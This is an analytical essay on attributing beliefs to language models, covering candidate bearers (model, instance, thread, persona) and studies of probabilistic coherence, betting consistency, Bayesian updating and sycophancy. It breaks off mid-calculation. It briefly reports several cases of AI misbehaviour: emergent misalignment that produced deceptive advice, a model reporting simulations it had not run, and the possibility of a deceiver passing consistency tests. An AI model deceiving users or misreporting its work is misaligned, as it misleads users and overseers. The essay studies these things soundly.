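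David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), denies that we talk to the model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons. A model is abstract and could exist even if no one ever ran it. It doesn't change during a conversation, though whatever the user is talking to seems to. Even a running model behaves so differently across contexts that no single description of its character fits. The last reason matters most for attributing beliefs, because beliefs attributed to the model will often predict behavior badly.

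A particular machine running the model is at least a concrete thing that changes over time, but machines don't correspond to conversations. One machine can process many conversations at once, so it may be answering yes to a question about amantadine for one patient and no for another. A service may also send successive turns of one conversation to machines in New York, Texas and California. If the belief belonged to the machine, the patient would be talking to three believers in turn without noticing.

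### The instance and the thread

An instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines run the computation. Chalmers compares this kind of entity to the shopping cart on a retailer's website. Many servers may maintain the cart, but customers can still put things in it and find them there later.

Services sometimes switch models during a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. The original instance then ends. Chalmers prefers to attribute beliefs to something that survives the switch, which he calls a "thread". In the definition that Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversational history of the one before as its own context.

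Chalmers sets five requirements for whatever we are talking to, as Beckmann and Butlin report them:

- Interactivity: it actually processes the inputs and produces the outputs that it seems to.
- Persistence: it lasts through the conversation.
- Coherence: its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
- Faithfulness: the beliefs and desires that the theory attributes to it are the ones it appears to have. (Chalmers calls them "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", to leave open whether they are real.)
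- Unity: it is a single system.

The model does badly on coherence, and the hardware does badly on persistence. An instance does better on both, but it doesn't last if the model changes partway through a conversation. A thread continues through such a change, but its parts may have different weights as well as different locations, which makes it less of a single system.

Threads can also branch. If someone copies a conversation and continues it in two windows, the definition gives two threads with a shared beginning. If one then recommends amantadine and the other advises against it, they disagree, even though both remember the same earlier answer as their own.

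Congdon thinks threads can exist only on a much smaller scale. Software could in principle alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and Congdon expects the text would still make sense. No single model would have produced that text, so Congdon ties any thread to the context and weights that produce a single token. But nobody could ask such a brief thread a second question, so attributing a belief to it would be useless for prediction.

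Goldstein and Lederman propose a rule that avoids this result in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin, the rule is to choose entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing coherent and relatively simple sets of beliefs and desires to them, without dividing the system too finely. A single token is too small a unit, and the whole model's behaviour is too varied to predict this way. In a comment on pauldfr's blog, Goldstein says that he and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent. He suspects that much talk about personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

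### Whether anything lasts through a conversation

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on consciousness, denies that any of these candidates is a lasting conversational partner. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes him at length. He points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, so ten exchanges might involve ten data centres. Many models are also "mixtures of experts", which use different sub-networks for different inputs. Birch calls the impression that somebody is there throughout the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

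Birch compares the situation to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. A full transcript of earlier appointments doesn't turn the new doctor into the old one. Keeling and Street reply that the new doctor would be psychologically continuous with the old one if the two doctors were functional duplicates with identical memories and dispositions. They argue that two instances of the same model are duplicates in this sense, but concede that this reply doesn't apply when a service switches between different models.

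Beckmann and Butlin reply by looking at what happens inside the model. Language models pass information from earlier tokens to later ones through components called attention heads. For each token, a head computes two lists of numbers, a key, which indicates what kind of information is available there, and a value, which contains the information. The software stores both in a cache. At a later token, the head computes a query q and compares it with every stored key kⱼ. In the standard design, the weight it gives to position j is

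aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

where d is the length of the key. The head then adds up the stored values in proportion to these weights and feeds the result into the processing of the current token. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Mixtures of experts work in the same way, because all tokens share the attention layers.

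Some of the information passed along these links resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line. Attention carried that representation forward, and the line ended in "rabbit".

The number of links doesn't refute Birch by itself. With fixed weights, the transcript almost completely determines the contents of the cache, so a fresh instance could recover practically all of the cache's information about the past by reading the text. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that services usually rebuild the cache this way when they move a conversation to another server.

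Their own experiment is better evidence, because it changed the model's cache without changing the transcript. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a character that claimed to be conscious, which Chalmers calls "Aura". Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. The researchers then shifted the cached keys and values for the model's own earlier words by about 15% towards its usual assistant character, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. On 12 further questions, its average score on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (Aura) fell from 5.5 to 2.1. So the model's earlier internal states affected its later answers in a way that the transcript alone can't explain.

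This was a preliminary test on one model. The edit would also disappear if a new server rebuilt the cache from the transcript, so Birch could still say that when a conversation moves between servers, only text connects what runs before the move to what runs after it. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the move may create a new instance, but they think we can also regard the two as one instance whose states the new server reconstructs.

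A change of model is more disruptive, because the new model can't use the old cache and has to form its own representations from the transcript. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then has two minds in succession, so they prefer the instance to the thread.

Their argument depends partly on what a belief is. Suppose the old model has called amantadine safe, and the new model reads this and continues to treat the drug as safe. A realist like Fodor has reason to count two beliefs with the same content, because a new internal state now produces the answers. An interpretationist can attribute one lasting belief to the thread if that predicts the answers just as well.

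### Roles and personas

The beliefs may instead belong to a character that the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed describing chatbots this way so that people could keep using words like "knows" and "thinks" without attributing to language models human characteristics that they lack. On this view, if a model playing a herbalist calls amantadine a poison, the herbalist believes it, much as Macbeth, rather than the actor playing him, believes the witches. A model that gives opposite answers in two conversations may then only have played two different characters.

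But an actor who plays Macbeth also has beliefs, and these explain the performance. Keeling and Street illustrate this problem with a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a bard. Callum can predict Roberta's next line from the queen's desire for order at court. He can predict it equally well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about the queen. The second explanation also covers moments when the players break off to argue about the rules. Since the two players' minds explain everything that adding the characters' minds would, Keeling and Street conclude that an interpretationist shouldn't count the queen and the bard as believers.

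They think that a chatbot's character is different because there is no equivalent of Roberta behind it. Several models may contribute to one character. They also cite evidence that a model trained as an assistant behaves much like a base model outside dialogues with users, and that attributing beliefs doesn't help to predict this behavior. The user doesn't simply invent the character either, the way the castaway in the film *Cast Away* invents one for his volleyball, Wilson. Two people who predict what a chatbot will say can correct their predictions against its answers, but nothing Wilson does would lead two castaways to agree about what he thinks.

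The comparison with Wilson is convincing, but the argument that there is no player is less so. An instance could have beliefs during a dialogue even if the model behaves unintelligibly outside one. The herbalist also seems very similar to Roberta's queen. If the user says "stop pretending", the model will probably return to its earlier opinion of amantadine. We can predict this if we attribute the beliefs to an assistant playing a herbalist, but not if we attribute them only to the herbalist.

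Beckmann and Butlin separate shallow roles like this from personas, which they define as stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that are recognisable across contexts. Part of their evidence comes from "emergent misalignment". Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to express anti-human views and give deceptive advice on unrelated subjects. Other researchers traced such changes to "persona vectors", directions in the model's activations that correspond to character traits. They could produce the behaviour by adding activation along the harmful direction and suppress it by subtracting that activation. Training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports moved models in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the harmful character was already available in the model.

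Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and compared the average activations for each role. Gemma 2 27B's activations have more than 4,000 dimensions, but four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. Qwen 3 32B needed eight and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19. The main direction ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles like ghost and demon. As Qwen drifted into the Aura character, its activations moved away from the assistant end, and when the researchers stopped them from moving too far, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

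None of this shows that each persona has its own beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study in which a direction that marks claims as true or false changed with the persona. In another, models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely the same. Emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly in that study. So a model could call amantadine a poison when playing a herbalist and still represent it as safe, but a deeper change of persona might alter that representation too.

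Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of treating personas as bearers of beliefs and desires. On the instance-persona view, a bearer is the part of one instance in which a single persona is active. When Qwen changes from assistant to Aura, one bearer replaces another, which explains why the beliefs and values change together. But we normally regard a person as the same individual even after a radical change. The railway worker Phineas Gage became so different after an iron rod passed through his head that acquaintances called him "no longer Gage", yet we still think of him as the same person. Aura can also access everything the assistant stored in the cache, so it would be an odd new individual, connected from the start to another's mental life.

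On the model-persona view, the bearer of a belief is the set of mechanisms that produce a running model's behaviour whenever a particular persona is active. A user who lost an account and then got the same model to take on the Aura persona again would have found the same individual. The main objection is that no memories or intentions pass between the conversations. If two users told Aura incompatible things about recent events, one bearer could believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times after different experiences. They admit that the view needs personas to have natural boundaries, for which the evidence is only partial. If training ever removed every persona except the assistant, the bearer would in effect be the model again.

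The candidates often disagree about whether two opposite answers come from one bearer or two:

| Bearer | Two conversations, same model and persona | One conversation, before and after a change of model | One conversation, before and after a change of persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One | Two | One |
| Hardware | Depends on the machines | Two | Depends on the machines |
| Instance | Two | Two | One |
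| Thread | Two | One | One |
| Persona within one instance | Two | Two | Two |
| Persona across instances | One | Two | Two |

### When the bearer is chosen for its coherence

Congdon objects that a single prompt to act as a villain can invert a chatbot's apparent beliefs, and that something so easily inverted is a prediction tied to its context, not a psychological state. Someone who attributes beliefs to personas can reply that the villain is a different persona, so no persona's beliefs were inverted. But the same reply can be made whenever the answers change. If every reversal counts as a change of persona, every persona will be consistent, even if the system answers at random.

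Goldstein and Lederman's warning against slicing too finely limits this problem, as the bit-counting test shows. Suppose a tester asks ten yes-or-no questions in each of 1,000 conversations and sorts the conversations into two personas by their answers to the first question. Recording each conversation's persona takes 1,000 bits, as many as listing the first answers, so the perfect agreement within each persona on that question saves no bits.

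The other nine questions can provide evidence. If the tester's description of each persona gets 95% of those 9,000 answers right, recording the errors takes about 2,580 bits. The total is then about 3,580 bits, plus the bits needed to state each persona's beliefs, compared with 10,000 for listing every answer. If the answers are as random as coin tosses, the nine questions still take about 9,000 bits, and the personas don't shorten the record. As with rules about drug names, a tester who has tried many ways of sorting should check the best one on new conversations.

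Some proposals are more open to the charge of circularity than others. Chalmers prefers the thread to the instance because it persists, which leaves open whether a thread's beliefs stay coherent when the model changes. But he rejected the model as the bearer of beliefs partly because it was incoherent, so he can't treat the greater coherence of threads as a discovery. The instance-persona view is more open to the charge, because its main advantage is that each bearer it picks out has coherent dispositions.

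A tester could avoid the circle by using the model's internal mechanisms to draw the boundary. The tester would measure the assistant direction on unrelated roles, choose a cut-off, and mark where each conversation crosses it before looking at any answers about amantadine. The answers within each segment could then turn out to be inconsistent. The boundary would be independent of the answers under test, though not of behaviour altogether, since researchers found the direction by having models play roles. This method requires access to the model's activations, which most users don't have.

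The tester could also use memory as an independent criterion, counting two answers as having the same bearer if the model had access to the first when it gave the second. Under this rule, a change of persona doesn't excuse reversing an answer. The rule is less clear when a chatbot's memory feature copies a few facts from one conversation into the next, because the tester would have to decide how much copying is enough.

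A tester without access to the internal states or the memory system can still fix a boundary in advance, such as one whole conversation with one named version of a model. The boundary may be somewhat arbitrary, but the tester can't redraw it after seeing the answers, so the bearer can fail the test. With this boundary, the two patients at the start received answers from two different bearers, which disagreed. A claim about the model becomes a claim about its instances, for example that 700 out of 1,000 called amantadine worth trying. That figure is more useful to a patient about to open a new conversation than a detailed account of what any one instance believed.

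## How to test whether the answers are consistent

Once a tester has settled what is believed and whose belief it is, the simplest test of consistency is to ask two related questions and compare the answers. But a model samples its words at random, so two answers can disagree by chance. The tester can learn more by asking many questions about the same matter, using some of the answers to estimate how strongly the model believes the claim, and then predicting the rest from that estimate. Smolin and Wilder based their experiments on this idea.

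### Sixteen questions about one patient

They gave 500 cases in each of three domains to nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, which is small and open, to GPT-5.6 Terra. In the first domain, each case was a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, each case was part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, each case was a social-science experiment, and the unknown was whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

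For every case, the researchers collected 16 outputs, each with its own prompt. Three prompts asked how likely the event was: as a number, as one of five ranges, and as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. One of these left the standard up to the model. The other 12 told it how confident to be before acting, in one of three ways:

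- Threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Error cost: missing a patient who has the disease costs four times as much as screening one who doesn't.
- Bet: accepting gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

All three amount to the same instruction. If the probability of disease is p, a bet that gains r points or loses one has an expected value of pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). With error costs, not screening has an expected cost of pr and screening has an expected cost of 1 − p, so screening is better under the same condition. Each value of r therefore corresponds to a threshold of

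t = 1/(r + 1).

The researchers used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The equivalence holds only for a model that solely maximizes expected points. A risk-averse model could reasonably decline the bet and still screen the patient.

### The link between belief and action

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They used most of the cases to learn how each output depends on z. For the rest, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

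This test would mean little if any relationship between z and the outputs were allowed. Sixteen yes-or-no answers can form 65,536 patterns, and a number with five decimal places can label each one. A z of 0.04217 might just mean "pattern number 4,217", which would reproduce the answers without resembling a belief. The researchers therefore required the link to be simple and monotone, so that a higher z could make screening more likely but never less likely. We would expect a belief that the patient is ill to work this way if the model prefers to screen ill people.

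For decisions with a stated threshold, cost or bet, one version of the link is

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold implied by the instruction and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The number β measures how sharply the model's actions respond to the gap between its belief and the threshold, and α measures its general readiness to act.

Suppose that α = 0, β = 3 and z = 0.30. The logit of 0.30 is −0.847 and the logit of 20% is −1.386, so at a threshold of 20%

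logit Pr(act) = 3 × (−0.847 + 1.386) ≈ 1.62,

which is a probability of 0.83. The logit of 33.3% is −0.693, so at that threshold the result is 3 × (−0.847 + 0.693) ≈ −0.46, a probability of 0.39. The model usually follows both instructions, but it fails to screen 17% of the time in the first case and screens when it shouldn't 39% of the time in the second. If β were 10, the two probabilities would be 0.995 and 0.18, much closer to those of an agent that always follows the threshold.

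The main analysis was more lenient because it fitted a separate α and β for every prompt and left out τ, so a model could apply the wrong threshold and still count as predictable. The researchers also tried a curved link. In another test, they added a second hidden number for each case, which should have improved the predictions if models had one degree of belief for talking and another for acting. Neither change detectably improved them.

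### How well one number predicts

The researchers scored the predictions in two ways. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases with different answers from the model that the prediction ranks in the correct order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the prediction accounts for, compared with always predicting the model's average answer to that prompt. A description such as "it nearly always says yes" therefore does not raise R².

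The most capable models had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 and an R² of 0.6 to 0.9. Weaker models scored much lower, and predictability broadly rose with general capability. The researchers then fitted the formula above on two of the three kinds of instruction and predicted decisions under the third, or fitted it on two domains and predicted decisions in the third. When they estimated z from other decisions, R² for the best models was still about 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the kind of instruction and the domain were new. This is the study's most impressive result, because a statistical program that had only learned how models respond to kidney patients would have no way to predict votes in Werewolf.

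Asking a strong model for a single probability works almost as well as asking all the questions. The researchers compared how far each kind of evidence raised predictions above chance, which is a concordance of 0.50. For example, if all the other answers give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the stated probability recovers 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive performance. For the best models, the actual share was over 90%.

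Concordance depends only on ranking, so a model could score perfectly even if its confidence threshold were twice as high for bets as for other decisions. The researchers therefore also estimated the threshold each model applied. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

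The comparison may make some of the weaker models look better than they are, because the researchers kept a case only if they could read all 16 of the model's answers. This rule excluded 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases.

### What a conversation adds

In the main experiment, a separate instance of the model answered each of the 16 prompts after writing its own reasoning. The successful predictions therefore support attributing a degree of belief about each case to the model as a whole. Another experiment measured how much more we learn from looking at a single instance.

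Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking them to settle on a number. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, giving 750 answers per model in each domain. The share of the variation within a case that comes from differences between pieces of reasoning is

V(between) / [V(between) + V(within)],

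where V(between) is the variance between pieces of reasoning and V(within) is the variance among answers that share one. It would be 0 if the reasoning made no difference and 1 if it completely determined the answer. It was typically about 0.5.

For each case, the researchers also drew 16 outputs from each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Evidence from the same piece of reasoning usually predicted the outputs better than evidence from another piece, sometimes much better, but evidence from the other piece still helped. So "DeepSeek thinks this patient is probably ill" is a useful attribution, and specifying the reasoning that the model has already written makes it more accurate. But half of the variation remained when the outputs shared the same reasoning, so an instance doesn't have one exact probability that it reports every time. The experiment did not include the strongest models, whose answers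 may vary less.

### When models bet against their stated confidence

Other experiments have found a much wider gap between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured how confident each model was about future events, then offered it $100 to bet at a prediction market's odds. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not.

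Millière and Buckner warn that a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capacity the test is meant to measure. Pal and colleagues tried to rule this out with a warm-up in which models bet on a fair coin, and every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side. But the warm-up would miss the natural mistake of simply backing the likelier outcome, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market price implies 80%. The better bet is that the event won't happen, because that side is underpriced, but a model making this mistake would bet that it will. The model might also treat the market price as evidence and raise its estimate to 75%, but this alone wouldn't explain the wrong bet, since "no" would still be underpriced.

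The bets were fairly consistent with one another. When the researchers told the models to maximise the logarithm of their money instead of the money itself, the correlation between the directions of the two sets of bets was around 90%. The bets could reflect a degree of belief that the models don't report, but a rule such as "back the market's favourite" would produce the same agreement.

Models also failed to make full use of their confidence when deciding whether to search for information. Pal and colleagues told them to use a reliable search tool only if they were unsure of an answer. Most searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was usually moderate, and for some models it was close to zero. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right, but they kept answering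 even when wrong answers carried such a heavy penalty that they would have done better to abstain.

These results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they seem to, partly because the models in the betting experiment were older, and Smolin and Wilder also found weaker models less coherent. Model strength can't fully explain the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The two studies also apply different standards. The model in the worked example above, with z = 0.30 and β = 3, fits the formula perfectly, yet when the threshold is 33.3% it acts 39% of the time, even though z is below the threshold. Pal and colleagues would count each of those actions as an inconsistency, whereas Smolin and Wilder would count the whole pattern as evidence of a noisy belief.

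### Whether a stated probability leaves something out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested stated probabilities without assuming anything about the model's preferences. Wilder also worked on this study, and the one described above builds on its theory. The test requires that the stated probability include all the information about the outcome that affects the model's decision, and that decisions shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises.

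To illustrate the first condition, suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's decisions used information that the 30% figure left out.

The researchers tested four models on 200 cases in each of four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other. The stated probabilities failed the first condition in all 16 combinations of model and setting, though mostly by small amounts. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, but by 15% for Llama 4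 Scout. The models did better on the second condition, which their decisions violated in only one combination. Decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction in nine combinations and were compatible with such a shift in the other six.

A model can fail the first condition even if a single degree of belief governs both its statements and its decisions. With two slightly unreliable thermometers, we still learn something about the temperature by reading the second after the first. Similarly, if a stated probability is a noisy reading of z, the decision is a second reading and can add information about the patient. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they estimated z from all 16 outputs instead of one, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the truth.

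### Negation, implication and combined probabilities

Degrees of belief should also obey the laws of probability. If a model gives a 60% chance that a film will score at least 95% on a review site and a 50% chance that it won't, its probabilities add up to 110%. Someone could sell it one ticket that pays $1 if the film reaches that score and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the model is certain to lose ten cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

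Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models. They checked whether the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, such as a claim and its negation, added up to 1. They also checked whether any event was given a higher probability than another event it implies (a score of at least 95% can't be more probable than a score of at least 90%), and whether two descriptions of the same event received the same probability. When they asked the questions in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked them in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

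Both figures are hard to interpret. A Dutch book is possible even if the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 101%, so the number of violations in separate chats doesn't show how large they were. When both questions are asked in one chat, a model that has just said 60% can get the second probability by subtraction, so a consistent answer shows little about what it believed before the first question.

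Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured the size of the errors and separated persistent incoherence from noise. In one of his examples, three newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. Given the newspapers' records, there is a 25.8% chance that this newspaper is careful. The chance that the plant will close is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

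0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for each of these quantities in separate conversations and compared the direct answer with the value their other answers implied. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

For some items, he repeated all the questions in three wordings. If the gap points in different directions as the wording changes, the model may just be unstable, but a gap that stays the same suggests that its judgements really conflict. In a simplified form, his estimate of the persistent gap is

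√(average of r̄² − σ²/3),

where r̄ is an item's average gap over the three wordings and σ² is the variance due to wording. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains after averaging three results. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap on the original wording, 0.26 on the logit scale. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, which is compatible with zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Asking again and averaging should therefore help with GLM much more than with Gemini.

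In Potash's experiment, the probabilities that models gave to alternative possibilities nearly always added up to 1, even across separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, but their forecasting questions left the model to settle on a number for itself, while Potash's prompts supplied the records it needed to work out an answer. Two of his models were coherent even on problems that described the evidence only in words such as "usually", so the difference between calculation and judgement doesn't fully explain the contrasting results. Incoherence was also a useful warning of error. Within every model, very incoherent direct answers were on average at least twice as far from the truth as slightly incoherent ones. Some of this link is inevitable, because two conflicting answers can't both be right.

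### Responding to evidence

A further requirement is that a model should revise its beliefs in a way that fits its other beliefs. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that amantadine is causing a patient's rash. It also says that the rash would have an 80% chance of clearing up after the patient stops the drug if the drug is the cause, and a 20% chance otherwise. If the rash clears up, Bayes' theorem requires the model to raise its 50% to

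(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested several ways for models to take in evidence. According to Filbry and colleagues, the tests compared models' new beliefs about four fixed hypotheses with the beliefs that followed from the models' own earlier answers. Chen and colleagues call the difference the "information processing gap". Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

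The rules of thumb often led to better results than exact calculation did. The researchers conclude that the probabilities that models supply for the calculation are inaccurate. In the rash example, if most rashes clear up within days whatever the patient does, 20% is much too low. A model that moved only to 60% would then be inconsistent, but it might be nearer the truth than one that moved to 80%.

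Written reasoning makes a large difference to how accurately models update probabilities. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of proteins and told models how the proteins' attributes were distributed within each class and how experimental results depended on those attributes. The models had to use both to work out how probable each class was after a series of results. Their probabilities were soon far from the correct ones without written reasoning, but almost exact with it. In a harder version that had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it hadn't run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

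Larger models also tend to do better at this. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how well models' changes in belief correlate with those the theorem predicts, and finds that the correlation rises with model size and capability. But the correlation can be high even if a model always changes its beliefs by only half as much as it should.

### Whether outputs reveal a credence

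Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that we might not know a model's credences even if it passes all these tests. They accept that models may have credences, but doubt the three usual ways of measuring them: asking for a number, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and looking up the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "True".

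A single stated number is unreliable because the model draws it at random and could have drawn another. Counting many answers seems better, but the proportions depend on the temperature. If a model gives each possible next token k a score xₖ, its probability at temperature T is

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T).

Suppose a model answers "yes" 75% of the time and "no" 25% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would answer "yes" 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 63% of the time at a temperature of 2. Another common setting restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 70% and a temperature of 1, the model would always answer "yes".

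Keeling and Street's partial solution is to sample at the temperature used in training, normally 1, with no limit on which tokens can appear. This removes the distortion, but they point out that nobody has explained why the resulting proportions should match the model's credences. Looking up the probabilities directly leaves a similar gap, because a 75% probability that the next word is "True" isn't the same as 75% confidence in the claim.

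Smolin and Wilder's method partly avoids these objections. They set the temperature to 1 and didn't treat any single answer as the belief. However, they used the stated probability to fix the scale of z. If a model always said 40% about patients it treated as 20% risks, its estimated z would be too high. The mistake would still show up in its decisions, because a model told to act at 20% would appear to wait until 40%. In the strongest models, the estimated thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which is evidence that the probabilities these models state roughly match the ones they act on.

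How much this establishes depends on what a credence is. Behaviourists treat credences as numbers that we work out from an agent's choices, and for them z is a good candidate. Mentalists treat credences as real mental states that cause the choices, and Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean this. A number that predicts 16 outputs is some evidence of such a state, but we calculate it without examining the model's internals. The number also doesn't settle what the state is about, because the relabelling argument applies to consistent probabilities too.

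### What these tests don't cover

Smolin and Wilder tested only questions with two possible answers and decisions that the model made once. An open-ended question such as "How should this patient manage her fatigue?" doesn't fit this format, and one number per case could not summarise a model's opinion about it. Other papers provide some evidence from longer tasks. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose a series of experiments, and the beliefs they stated matched their choices well. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures coherence separately in each round of a game, which can show whether a model becomes less coherent as play continues.

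The results also go out of date quickly. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.6, and many of these are probably more consistent, since consistency has tended to rise with capability. But Potash found persistent conflicts in several newer models, so a tester can't assume that a recent model is coherent.

Yamin and colleagues show that when both of their conditions hold, the model behaves the same as some nearly rational agent who really has the stated belief. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also behave this way, so passing the test doesn't prove that the stated belief is sincere.

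### Running a test

To test a model's beliefs about the drug amantadine, a tester should start with an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a patient stopping the drug within three months because of side effects. The tester could write 100 varied patient profiles and ask about each in separate conversations, using the same model version and settings. The questions should cover the probability that the event will happen, the probability that it won't, and decisions at several thresholds. They should also cover a broader event, such as the patient stopping the drug for any reason.

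The tester should also repeat some questions word for word, to find out how much the answers vary by chance. If a model says "yes" to a question with probability p, two identical requests will get the same answer with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

In the worked example, p was 0.39 at the 33.3% threshold, so answers to two identical requests would agree only 52% of the time. If the tester rewrites that instruction as a bet and answers to the two versions also agree 52% of the time, the rewording has had no detectable effect.

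Tests of stated probabilities also need a baseline for how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose a model's answers to the same question typically vary by five percentage points (one standard deviation). The sum of the probabilities for an event and its negation will then vary by about √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points, so a single total of 106% is unremarkable. The average total over 25 independent pairs should vary by only about 1.4 points, so an average of 106% would be strong evidence of incoherence.

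| Test | Sign of a pass | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predict decisions from stated probabilities, using new patients | Predictions beat the model's usual answer | Predictions do no better than its usual answer |
| Raise the threshold from 10% to 33.3% | The model acts for fewer patients, mainly dropping those with stated probabilities in between | Decisions barely change, or the model acts for more patients |
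| Replace the threshold with an equivalent cost or bet | Decisions agree about as often as repeated requests do | The model consistently demands more confidence in one version |
| Ask about the event and its negation | The average total approaches 100% as repeats accumulate | The average total settles somewhere else |
| Ask about the event and a broader event | The broader event is at least as probable on average | The narrower event stays more probable after many repeats |

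A failure on one row needn't rule out every attribution. If a model ranks patients sensibly but bets only when its confidence is higher than necessary, the tester can still say which patients it considers most at risk. But the tester shouldn't rely on the exact percentages or expect the model to follow an instruction to act at 20%.

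## How to test whether the belief is stable

Suppose a model says that amantadine is safe for a patient. The user then pastes in a laboratory report showing that the patient has severe kidney disease, and the model says that the drug is dangerous for her. Its belief has changed, as it should, because the report is relevant to the drug's safety. If the model had made the same change after reading something irrelevant, such as a page of recipes, its belief would be unstable.

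Counting changed answers alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A model that ignored the laboratory report would even score better on this measure than one that used it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two rates in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. "Unsupported yielding" is how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees without offering evidence. "Rational updating" is how often it corrects a wrong answer when it receives relevant evidence.

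The line between pressure and evidence isn't sharp, because people who disagree are sometimes right. Suppose users are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions of this kind, and a model that is 90% confident that the drug is safe hears a user say that it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the model's confidence should fall to

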